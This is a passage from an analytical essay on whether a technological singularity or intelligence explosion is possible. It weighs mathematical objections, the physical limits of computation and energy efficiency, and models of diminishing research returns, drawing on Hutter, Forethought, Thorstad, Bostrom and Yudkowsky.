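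### Can a program produce more than it contains?

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, collected arguments against self-improving software. The most precise came from Matt Mahoney and concerns algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them.

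Suppose that a program receives no input and writes its own successor, which writes another, and so on. Anyone who wants to reproduce the *n*th program needs only the first program and the number *n*. Writing down *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the *n*th program can be more complex than the first by at most roughly that amount:

- After a thousand generations, the gain is at most about 10 bits.
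- After a million generations, it is at most about 20 bits.
- After a billion generations, it is at most about 30 bits, or less than four letters of ordinary text.

Mahoney's mathematics looks right, but complexity is a poor measure of ability because it ignores running time. A short program can play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation to the end of the game, but it would take far too long to be usable. A program that chooses moves almost as good in a second is much more useful, even if its complexity is no higher. So a program sealed off from the world could calculate for a year and store the useful results in a successor much more capable than itself. DeepMind's AlphaZero came fairly close to this in 2017, when it learned to play chess at a superhuman level from only the rules and games against itself.

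Mahoney's limit also does not apply to a system that takes in data. One megabyte of experimental results can contain up to 8 million bits of new information. Turing expected machines to get most of their knowledge this way. In a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, J. Storrs Hall quotes Turing's estimate that about sixty people might need fifty years to write an intelligent program by hand. Turing preferred to write a program like a child's mind and then educate it.

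An opinion article by Mind Matters (2019) used a related result, the data processing inequality, under which processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about something else. If a photograph of a number plate is too blurred to distinguish an 8 from a 3, no software can recover the digit from that photograph alone. A second photograph might show which digit it is, and the article accepted that more data brings more information. It concluded that the bottleneck in improving AI is how fast a system can process data, which does not prove that a singularity is impossible.

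Yampolskiy also sketched a short proof by contradiction. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but it rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the original program could solve the problem after all. This contradicts the assumption, so no program can give itself a new ability.

If this proof worked, it would also show that nobody can learn anything. It uses "cannot solve" to mean both "cannot solve now" and "cannot solve even after changing". A woman who cannot swim today may, without contradiction, be able to swim after a month of lessons, and a program that cannot solve a problem now may be able to become one that can.

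Another objection is that a system might have to understand itself completely before it could improve itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which lacks the mental capacity to understand how a squirrel's brain works. As a machine became more complex, the difficulty of understanding itself could grow faster than its intelligence. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander similarly argued that people would need complete self-knowledge to design anything more intelligent than themselves. Chalmers replied that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce intelligence by a different route from ours, without anyone fully understanding the result. Developers have since largely done this with neural networks, and a machine that did AI research could presumably do the same.

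### Proving that a new version is better

A machine that rewrites itself has to judge whether the new version is an improvement. Rice's theorem seems to make this impossible. It implies that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy gives "being very intelligent" as an example of such a property.

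But the theorem only rules out a method that works for *every* program. People and machines can still prove things about particular programs, especially ones they wrote with a proof in mind. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disagreed with an earlier paper by Alfonseca and colleagues about how far Rice's theorem applies to traits such as being intelligent, contained or moral.

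Löb's theorem creates a subtler difficulty. A consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true. Suppose a machine will hand over to a successor only after proving that everything the successor proves is true. It can't prove this about a successor that uses the same rules, let alone stronger ones. It could approve only successors with weaker rules, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

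Despite these theorems, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed the Gödel machine, a program that uses proofs to improve itself. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal and what it knows about its surroundings. While one part of the program works on the task, another searches for a proof that a specific rewrite of the code would serve the goal better than continuing to search. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the code, including the part that searches for proofs. Some useful rewrites have no proof, so the machine will never make them. But the design shows that a machine can make provable improvements to itself without contradiction.

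The problem is the amount of computation the search requires. Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with methods that search through all possible programs up to some length, and he considers such searches infeasible in practice. There are 2³⁰⁰ strings of 300 bits, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros, and 300 bits is enough for only about 37 characters of code, which is much shorter than even a short useful program.

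In practice, developers test new versions instead of proving anything about them. A mediocre chess player can find out which of two grandmaster-level programs is stronger by letting them play a few hundred games, without having to understand any of the moves. The AI researchers Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson argued that experiment was the only workable approach for programs that modify themselves.

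Testing for improvement is also difficult. A new version may be better at chess and worse at poker, and someone has to decide whether that counts. Nobody has a good test for general intelligence far above the human level. Yampolskiy also worries that small, undetected errors could accumulate over many generations until the system breaks down. These serious engineering problems could slow a feedback loop or make it unsafe, but they do not make it impossible.

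### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the brain

The most ambitious recent argument is Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith's, in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, set out its structure and criticised it. According to Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the argument runs roughly as follows:

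1. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (broadly, the brain) in software.
2. That system is a complex system.
3. Nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behaviour of a complex system.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and a singularity is impossible too.

In the technical sense used here, a complex system's behaviour depends on more of its history than the last step or two, and averaging over time or space loses information that matters. Landgrebe and Smith consider turbulent water one of the simplest examples. They say they mean mathematical impossibility, the kind Turing established for the halting problem.

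Rapaport's main reply is that Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof. They show that *existing* mathematics cannot model the brain precisely enough and then conclude that no mathematics ever could. They admit that mathematicians will invent new kinds of models but say that the necessary revolution in mathematics is impossible, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport points out that people who lived before calculus could not have imagined it either. The specialists on complex systems whom Landgrebe and Smith rely on even describe such systems as "algorithmic".

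Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most practical impossibility, and only with current mathematical techniques, which is a much weaker result than their title suggests.

He also rejects the first premise. AI researchers want a machine that does what intelligent people do, and it need not do it the way a brain does. Nor does it have to be perfect, since people drive cars and hold conversations without a perfect model of the world. (Rapaport suggests that incomplete models may even be necessary, because an agent that attended to everything would be too overwhelmed to act.)

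The more important objection seems to be that a simulated brain might soon stop predicting what a particular person would do and still behave intelligently. A simulation of the weather similarly diverges from the real weather over time, which ruins the forecast, but the simulated storms can still be realistic.

Landgrebe and Smith also claimed that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Chatbots trained on huge quantities of text now come much closer to this than the claim would suggest, although they still make mistakes. Rapaport denies that such chatbots really understand language, but as with Floridi's dishwasher, that does not determine what they can do.

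### Does intelligence have a ceiling?

An intelligence explosion might start and then run out of room. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, who is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity, examined this possibility in his commentary on Chalmers. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, used a definition that he had developed with Shane Legg, on which intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure is

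Υ(*agent*) = the sum, over all computable environments, of 2^(−K) × V.

Here V is how well the agent is expected to do in an environment, and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity, so simpler environments count for more. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. The scores lie between 0 and 1.

The agent with the highest possible score on this measure is one that Hutter calls AIXI. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because it would need infinite computing power. Real machines can approximate it but cannot beat its score, which at first sight means that intelligence cannot explode.

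Tic-tac-toe shows how a ceiling would work. A child can learn to play it perfectly, and a superintelligent machine could do no better. In chess, perfect play also exists but is out of reach, so programs can keep getting closer to it. If perfect play scores 1 and successive programs score 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, the gains shrink towards zero. But if the same programs are measured by 1/(1 − score), they get 10, 100 and 1,000, and the number goes to infinity as play approaches perfection. Hutter thought the first scale was more plausible for chess, and that the second shows an explosion only in the numbers. But he added that when very capable agents compete, a tiny advantage may decide the outcome, as a split second does in a race.

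The practical importance of a ceiling on intelligence depends on how far below it humans are. If we were close to the maximum, as we are in tic-tac-toe, Chalmers's first structural obstacle would be real and intelligence could grow little further. Hutter could not rule this out, but he saw no good reason why humans should be near the top, given how far we are above dogs and how far dogs are above worms. A ceiling far above us would exclude infinite intelligence but still allow everything that worries or excites people about a singularity. Hutter predicted that this century may see a technological explosion that deserves the name "singularity".

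### Speed and intelligence

Yudkowsky's doubling example describes machines that get faster, and Hutter argued that this does not necessarily make them more intelligent. If a simulated world and the minds of its inhabitants all sped up a thousandfold, the inhabitants would notice only that the world outside their computer had slowed down. They would be no better at solving problems, although their solutions would reach us sooner.

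If only the thinkers speed up, they have more time to consider each observation, and their decisions should improve. But there may be a limit to what anyone can learn from a fixed amount of information. A doctor with a thousand years to think about a single blood test might still be unable to make the diagnosis. Hutter also considered an intelligence explosion implausible if computing power stayed fixed, even with better algorithms. This judgment, which he did not prove, bears directly on the idea that software improvements alone could cause an explosion.

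The distinction matters less for some definitions of a singularity than for others. Researchers who were a hundred times faster but no cleverer could still compress years of work into months, if their experiments and computers kept up. This speedup would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion, but it might never produce AI++, because a faster mind could still be unable to have certain ideas.

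### What the arguments would exclude if they were sound

Landgrebe and Smith's argument would exclude human-level AI altogether. The Lucas-Penrose argument and Bringsjord's claim that humans are in M3 would exclude it only on ordinary computers, since they might not apply to a machine built on the right physical processes. If any of the three were sound, a singularity that started from human-level AI on ordinary computers would be impossible. These arguments would have the largest consequences, but each depends on a premise that its defenders have not established.

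Bringsjord's main argument and Hutter's ceiling would rule out only unlimited growth. Machines could still become far more intelligent than people, unless people are already near the top of M2 or close to AIXI. Mahoney's result is narrower still, because it limits the information in a sealed program, not what the program can do.

The theorems of Rice and Löb do not rule out human-level AI or unlimited growth. They limit what a machine can prove about its successors, so a machine may have to take risks when it replaces itself. Yampolskiy's proof by contradiction would rule out all self-improvement, including ordinary learning, which is a good reason to think it is wrong.

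## How much room do the laws of physics leave?

Even if no theorem rules out a singularity, physics limits how much computing a machine can do, and so how far an intelligence explosion could go. Every computer uses energy, takes up space and sends signals no faster than light. Physicists can calculate some of the resulting limits precisely, but those are so far above today's technology that they are a poor guide to what engineers will achieve. Estimates of the limits that matter sooner are much rougher.

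### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that no computer can erase information for free. Erasing one bit (a single 0 or 1) releases at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-watt device uses one joule per second, which is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures.

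In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains that the information in an erased bit has to go somewhere. If it moves to another part of the computer, the computer hasn't really erased it. If it passes into the random motion of molecules, it makes that motion more disordered, which produces heat.

Many ordinary operations erase information as a side effect. The operation AND takes two bits and returns 1 only if both are 1. When the output is 0, nobody can tell from it whether the inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. The operation NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information, so in principle it need not release any heat.

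In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with operations that lose no information. One such operation, the Toffoli gate, takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, and the inputs are still there. So Landauer's limit applies to computers that erase information, as today's do, and a "reversible" computer, which erases none, could go below it. Building one would require substantially redesigning the hardware, which is why Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) left reversible machines out of their estimates in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*.

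Cooling the computer also lowers the minimum, because T is smaller. But on Earth the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

### The limits on speed

A second kind of limit is on operations per second. In the 1960s Hans-Joachim Bremermann argued that quantum mechanics restricts how fast matter can process information. His limit is usually written as mc²/h, where m is the computer's mass, c the speed of light and h Planck's constant. For one kilogram this is about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. Other physicists criticised his reasoning, partly because they thought he had misread the uncertainty principle.

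Lloyd started from a later theorem by Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. A system with average energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to change into a state that is fully distinguishable from its present one (ħ is h divided by 2π). Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most

2E/πħ operations per second.

One kilogram of matter has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy (E = mc²), which allows at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, four times Bremermann's figure. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each then has less energy and runs more slowly.

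Nobody expects to build this computer, because it would have to use its entire mass as energy for calculating. That is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about the energy released by 21 megatons of TNT. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* considers a more realistic machine that stores its bits in atomic nuclei and puts its limit at about 10³⁹ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second. Each arithmetic operation consists of many elementary steps, but the gap is still enormous.

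The speed of light sets a third limit, because a signal takes at least distance ÷ c to arrive. Ho and his co-authors point out that light travels only 16 centimetres during one tick of the H100's clock. If one processor requests data from another 250 metres away, the round trip takes at least 1.7 millionths of a second, or about 3,000 ticks. So the parts of a large, fast machine can't all communicate constantly with one another.

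The speed of light limits a computer much less than the speed of nerve signals limits a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at roughly 100 metres per second, so a signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of a small country could send a signal from one end to the other as quickly as a brain does.

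Together these limits rule out a singularity in the strict sense, at least if current physics is right. A finite amount of matter can perform only finitely many operations in a finite time, and nobody can gather an infinite amount of matter in a finite time, because nothing travels faster than light. Even steady exponential growth in computing must eventually end, because the volume a civilisation can reach, expanding at the speed of light, grows only with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than any exponential.

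This does little to weaken the position of people who take intelligence explosions seriously. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, isn't sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. Researchers use equations that go to infinity because these equations may describe part of the rise well, just as an exponential describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish. Some measures, such as a rescaled chess score, can also go to infinity without any physical quantity becoming infinite. Ord's example is the average time between a machine's mistakes, which becomes infinite once the machine stops making any.

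### Comparing a brain and a chip with the limit

The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and draws up to about 700 watts, so it uses up to about 7.1 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. Landauer's minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so it appears that chips could become about 250 million times more efficient.

That comparison is misleading, because Landauer's minimum is for erasing *one* bit and an arithmetic operation erases many. The apparent room shrinks as the count becomes more realistic:

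1. A 16-bit operation takes in two 16-bit numbers and returns one, so it loses at least 16 bits. That leaves room for a 15-million-fold improvement.
2. The circuit also erases intermediate results. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800 transistors, and that roughly 10% of a chip's transistors switch at a time. Counting 480 switches as 480 erasures leaves a factor of about 500,000.
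3. A transistor that switched at Landauer's minimum would make constant errors, because random heat would flip it. Even the most optimistic figure that Ho and colleagues use for a reliable switch is about ten times the minimum. That leaves a factor of about 50,000, and their most pessimistic figure leaves only about 1,500.

The human brain uses about 20 watts. Researchers find it much harder to estimate how many operations it performs, since neurons don't do arithmetic and there is disagreement about how much of their chemistry matters. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith found that estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software.

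*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought, uses a similar figure. It puts the learning in a human lifetime at 10²⁴ operations, which comes to about 10¹⁵ per second over 30 years (about a billion seconds).

The table compares operations per joule. The last row uses Forethought's assumption that an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits. Two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out, which erases 8 bits, and the intermediate steps erase a few more. The precision differs between rows, so twofold or threefold differences mean little.

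| System | Operations per joule |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| Chips in 2025, according to Forethought | about 10¹³ |
| Human brain | 5 × 10¹³ (from 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵) |
| Ceiling for ordinary silicon, 4-bit, according to Ho and colleagues | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| Landauer's limit with 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On the middle estimate, the brain is about five times as efficient as the chips of 2025. On the lowest estimate it is less efficient than an H100, and on the highest it is hundreds of times more efficient than the 2025 chips. Even the highest estimate is thousands of times below the efficiency that Landauer's limit allows, so nothing suggests that the brain is as efficient as physics permits.

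The blog post *Scaling, Scarcity, and the Physical Reality of AI Progress* contrasts the brain's 20 watts with data centres that use gigawatts, and takes this as a hint that AI may be approaching fundamental physical limits. I𝗍 is better evidence for the opposite conclusion. A brain is a physical object, so if it does more with 20 watts than a machine does with far more power, physics must permit better machines. (A data centre also serves a huge number of people at once, so comparing it with one brain isn't fair.)

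### How much better can silicon chips get?

Almost all current processors use CMOS, a technology in which silicon transistors switch on and off and lose most of their stored energy as heat. Ho and colleagues estimated that CMOS chips could eventually perform 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times as many as chips performed in 2023.

They considered the transistors first. A four-bit operation requires between 30 and 3,000 switches, and each switch uses between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules. If only the transistors used energy, the limit would be between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule. The low end is only about 14 times what 2023 chips achieve, so "200 times" is the middle of a very wide range.

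Wires add to the energy a chip uses. Moving one bit across a modern chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), while the circuitry for a 16-bit operation uses only about 150. Smaller transistors need less energy, but a centimetre of wire still needs about as much as before to carry a signal at a given voltage. Better insulating materials could reduce this by perhaps a factor of four. Spacing the wires further apart would also reduce it, but signals would then have further to travel, and light covers only 16 centimetres per clock tick.

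Since 2000 the energy efficiency of computers has doubled about every 2.7 years. A 200-fold gain is between seven and eight doublings, so at that pace CMOS would reach its limit in the mid-2040s. AI systems that designed chips faster than people do could reach it sooner, but they would need a different technology to go further.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

More efficient chips are only one way to get more out of computers. Forethought divides the possible gains into better software, better chips and more chips, and measures all three in "effective compute". Software that does the same job with half the computing power doubles effective compute, just as having twice as many chips would.

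| Source of gains | Room for improvement | Main obstacle to speed |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹² times (10⁹ to 10¹⁵) | Experiments and training runs |
| Chip technology | about 100 times with ordinary silicon; about 10⁶ times near Landauer's limit | Developing new manufacturing methods |
| Chip production | about 10⁵ times with energy captured on Earth; about 10¹⁴ times with all the Sun's energy | Building factories, power supplies and data centres |

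The ceilings differ because chip technology is limited by the energy each operation needs, while production is limited by the energy supply. Forethought's factor of 100 for chip technology is the estimate by Ho and colleagues, rounded down. AI chips used perhaps 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote. Raising that share 100-fold and capturing 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now would allow 300,000 times as much computing. Sunlight reaches the Earth at roughly 170,000 terawatts and people use about 20, so the production estimate amounts to capturing around a third of that sunlight.

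The software figure comes from a comparison with human learning. Before GPT-6 existed, Forethought assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations, 100,000 times as many as a human lifetime of learning. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, software could become at least 100,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, which we know is possible. Forethought then multiplied this by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution probably didn't find the best possible learning algorithm.

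I am wary of leaning on any of this.

The 100,000-fold gap depends on an assumed size for GPT-6 and on the assumption that an operation in a brain is as useful as one in a neural network. It also leaves out evolution, which gave the brain a good starting point for learning. The second factor is a judgment about how much better a learner could be than a brain, and nobody has built such a learner to test it.

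The three also improve at different speeds. Software takes the least time to improve, while Chan and colleagues say the manufacturing and construction behind new hardware take years. Ord thinks designing a successor to the most advanced current method of printing chips could take decades. Software improvements could therefore start an explosion soonest, but their ceiling is also the hardest to estimate.

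Forethought uses this division to distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software explosion, better software is enough to keep progress accelerating. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI and robots to build more chips as well. Multiplying the ceilings gives the most that each could achieve:

| Type of explosion | Maximum gain in effective compute | Number of doublings |
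|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10¹² times | 40 |
| AI-technology | about 10¹⁸ times | 60 |
| Full-stack, with energy captured on Earth | about 10²³ times | 76 |
| Full-stack, with all the Sun's energy | about 10³² times | 106 |

For comparison, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training GPT-4 took between 10⁵ and 10⁶ times as much effective compute as training GPT-2, which mostly wrote grammatical but meaningless text. A software explosion that reached Forethought's ceiling would be equivalent to multiplying effective compute by that factor about twice more.

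These are ceilings, and progress could stop well short of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures for the following decade are much lower. They expected the largest training runs to grow about 10,000-fold before hitting power shortages and other limits, and algorithms to become about 1,000 times more efficient. Together, these would be a ten-million-fold gain, or about 23 doublings.

### Is there room far above the human level?

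*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists the physical limits on any superintelligent system. They include Landauer's and Bremermann's limits, the speed of light, and the Bekenstein bound, which caps how much information a region of space with finite energy can hold. The report also lists slow experiments that no simulation can replace, and the time and energy needed to move matter.

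Genewein and colleagues think we can rarely tell from these limits whether a superintelligent system could do a specific thing, such as cure ageing. But they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, especially if many systems work together. Computers can run faster, hold more in memory and share what they learn by copying it, and all these advantages grow with computing power. Genewein and colleagues expect diminishing returns or limits on effective compute to determine where progress stops.

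A rough calculation supports them. They set a high bar for superintelligence, which includes outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a problem, and doing so about ten times faster. If there are 30,000 experts and each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, doing the same thinking ten times faster requires 3 × 10²⁰ operations per second. H100s would need about 210 megawatts for this, the scale of a large data centre, while chips at the silicon ceiling would need about 64 kilowatts. If a brain performs 10¹⁷ operations per second, H100s would need about 21 gigawatts and chips at the ceiling about 6.4 megawatts.

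So physics leaves plenty of room for a singularity in the loose sense, a long but bounded rise to far above the human level. The calculation assumes that software gets as much out of each operation as a brain does. It also leaves out the time and energy chips need to fetch data from memory and from one another, which Genewein and colleagues warn can become the main constraint as models grow.

The largest unknown is how far software can improve on a fixed stock of chips. Landauer's formula gives the minimum energy for erasing a bit, but no comparable formula gives the minimum computing power for a given level of intelligence. Hutter doubted that intelligence could explode without more computing power, whereas Forethought's estimate allows a trillion-fold gain. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling about threefold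 per year. At that rate, software would take about 10 years to improve 100,000-fold, which would match the brain on Forethought's assumptions, and about 25 years to improve a trillion-fold.

It is also unknown how much those gains would increase machines' ability. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, a trillion-fold increase provides only twelve steps. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, the same increase would take machines further beyond humans than any existing test could measure.

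## Would diminishing returns make the loop fade?

A trillion-fold improvement in software could be physically possible and still take a thousand years to find. An intelligence explosion needs machine researchers to multiply or improve faster than the remaining discoveries get harder.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that the case for a singularity depends on an enormous amount of growth, which its advocates have given little reason to expect. He is willing to assume that "general intelligence" is a meaningful idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He also accepts that his arguments don't make a singularity physically impossible.

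### Fishing in a deep pond

Many advocates imagine a machine hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than a person. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, a thousandfold rise would take almost 350 years. If intelligence doubled every two years, the same rise would take about 20 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a much faster model. In that model, intelligence doubles after 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

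A singularity also requires fast growth to last. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues published a model in which it became infinite by 2026. The population in 2026 is about 8 billion, and Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He expects AI research to slow down because the easiest discoveries are made first and aren't replaced, so each new one takes longer to find. Drug research has had diminishing returns. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s.

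Thorstad's example closest to AI comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. They studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The industry kept up this pace between 1971 and 2014, but a doubling at the end of the period took about 18 times as much research as one at the start.

AI systems doing research would face this problem too. Thorstad accepts that they would be much better than humans at learning what others already know, which takes human researchers years. But once someone has made the easy discoveries, only hard ones remain for both humans and AI systems.

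He also argues that computers' intelligence has not grown in proportion to their hardware. Neil Thompson and his colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, and found that in each field computing power had grown exponentially while performance had improved only linearly. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

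The straight lines are weaker evidence than they look, because they have the same problem of scale as the proportionality thesis. Chess researchers measure strength in Elo points, which Ord points out are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points a decade is improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds of winning. Thorstad invites advocates to produce a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, but that is too easy, and such a measure would not show that a higher-scoring machine was better at AI research.

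Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence is fair when someone predicts that general intelligence will rise a thousandfold within two years. It has less force against the prediction that AI progress will run ten times faster for a year, which is all Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires.

### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom had tried to show why the fishing might stay easy. He wrote the speed of progress as a ratio:

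rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for its quality, and recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise intelligence by one unit. The rate of change of intelligence is optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. If a machine of intelligence I does the design work, its optimisation power should be roughly proportional to I, so with constant recalcitrance its intelligence grows exponentially. To get an explosion, Bostrom assumed that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. The rate of change is then proportional to I ÷ (1/I), or I², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

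Bostrom offered several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers could simplify the first brain emulation so that it ran faster, train a machine on the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. Thorstad finds these gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would continue for long. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might produce superintelligence, but Thorstad replies that Bostrom gave no evidence for this.

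The assumption that recalcitrance falls as 1/I rests on Moore's law. Bostrom supposed that computer capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort going into chip research grew eighteenfold over the period, and concludes that recalcitrance has been *rising*.

Thorstad is right that the research effort needed to double the number of transistors on a chip rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, but his conclusion doesn't follow for chips. Doubling every two years for those 43 years makes about 21.5 doublings, or a three-million-fold increase. In 2014 the industry was therefore adding about three million times as many transistors to a chip each year as in 1971, with 18 times the research, so the effort needed to add one transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. This is the fall in recalcitrance, which Bostrom defined as effort per unit, though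 he assumed a fall 18 times larger.

Thorstad can still reasonably answer that more transistors are not the same as more intelligence. Doubling a chip's transistors does not double the chip design it can do, so Moore's law could continue for decades without speeding itself up. A useful test of the feedback loop needs a quantity that both measures progress and determines how much research gets done.

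### Returns on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the problem to a nuclear chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of new neutrons that result from each old one, is below 1. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's team started the first man-made self-sustaining reaction at the University of Chicago. Its k was 1.0006, so the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

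The pile was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons are released late, when the products of fission decay. If all the neutrons had been released immediately and k had still been 1.0006, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round multiplies the neutrons.

Yudkowsky described what low, middling and high values of k might mean for AI:

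- **Well below 1: a fizzle.** Many problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. If a million units of work bring a return of log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 units, reinvesting those 20 raises the return by only 0.00003. Even millions of artificial geniuses would achieve little more than one.
- **Slightly above 1: combustion.** The world economy is already full of intelligent people who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would raise the growth rate gradually, as machines took over more of the work.
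- **Far above 1: an explosion.** An AI system would quickly improve its own software or get access to more hardware, and use the extra ability to make further improvements.

He defended the idea of an intelligence explosion, partly with evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not require exponentially more effort. He also pointed out that people have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI system could make equivalent improvements to itself.

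The point about neurons is a good reason not to treat past economic growth as a ceiling. The evolutionary evidence is much weaker. Yudkowsky called his comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and it covers only one period in the evolution of one lineage. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person also applies here, because high returns at one time do not show how long they will last.

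Yudkowsky suggested that each side write its assumptions about returns as formulas, so that people could check them against history. He did not provide a finished model, but economists already had one that others could adapt.

### The growth equation

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, had published a model of how research produces ideas in 1995. For AI software it becomes

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

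Here A is the quality of the software and E is research effort. If this year's software needs a third as much compute as last year's to do the same job, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A is rising.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers contribute. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. This is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

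growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that a fixed group of researchers can achieve. To keep the growth rate steady, they need more colleagues. Doubling the effort multiplies the top of the fraction by 2^λ, which is enough to pay for λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

r = λ/β

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A measures how efficiently they run, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Research effort is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is now just a constant. (If A measures how efficiently developers *train* AI systems, the systems become more capable instead of more numerous. Chan and colleagues still use E = kA for this case, but call the assumption "potentially questionable".) Putting kA in place of E gives

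growth rate of A = (kA)^λ ÷ A^β = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

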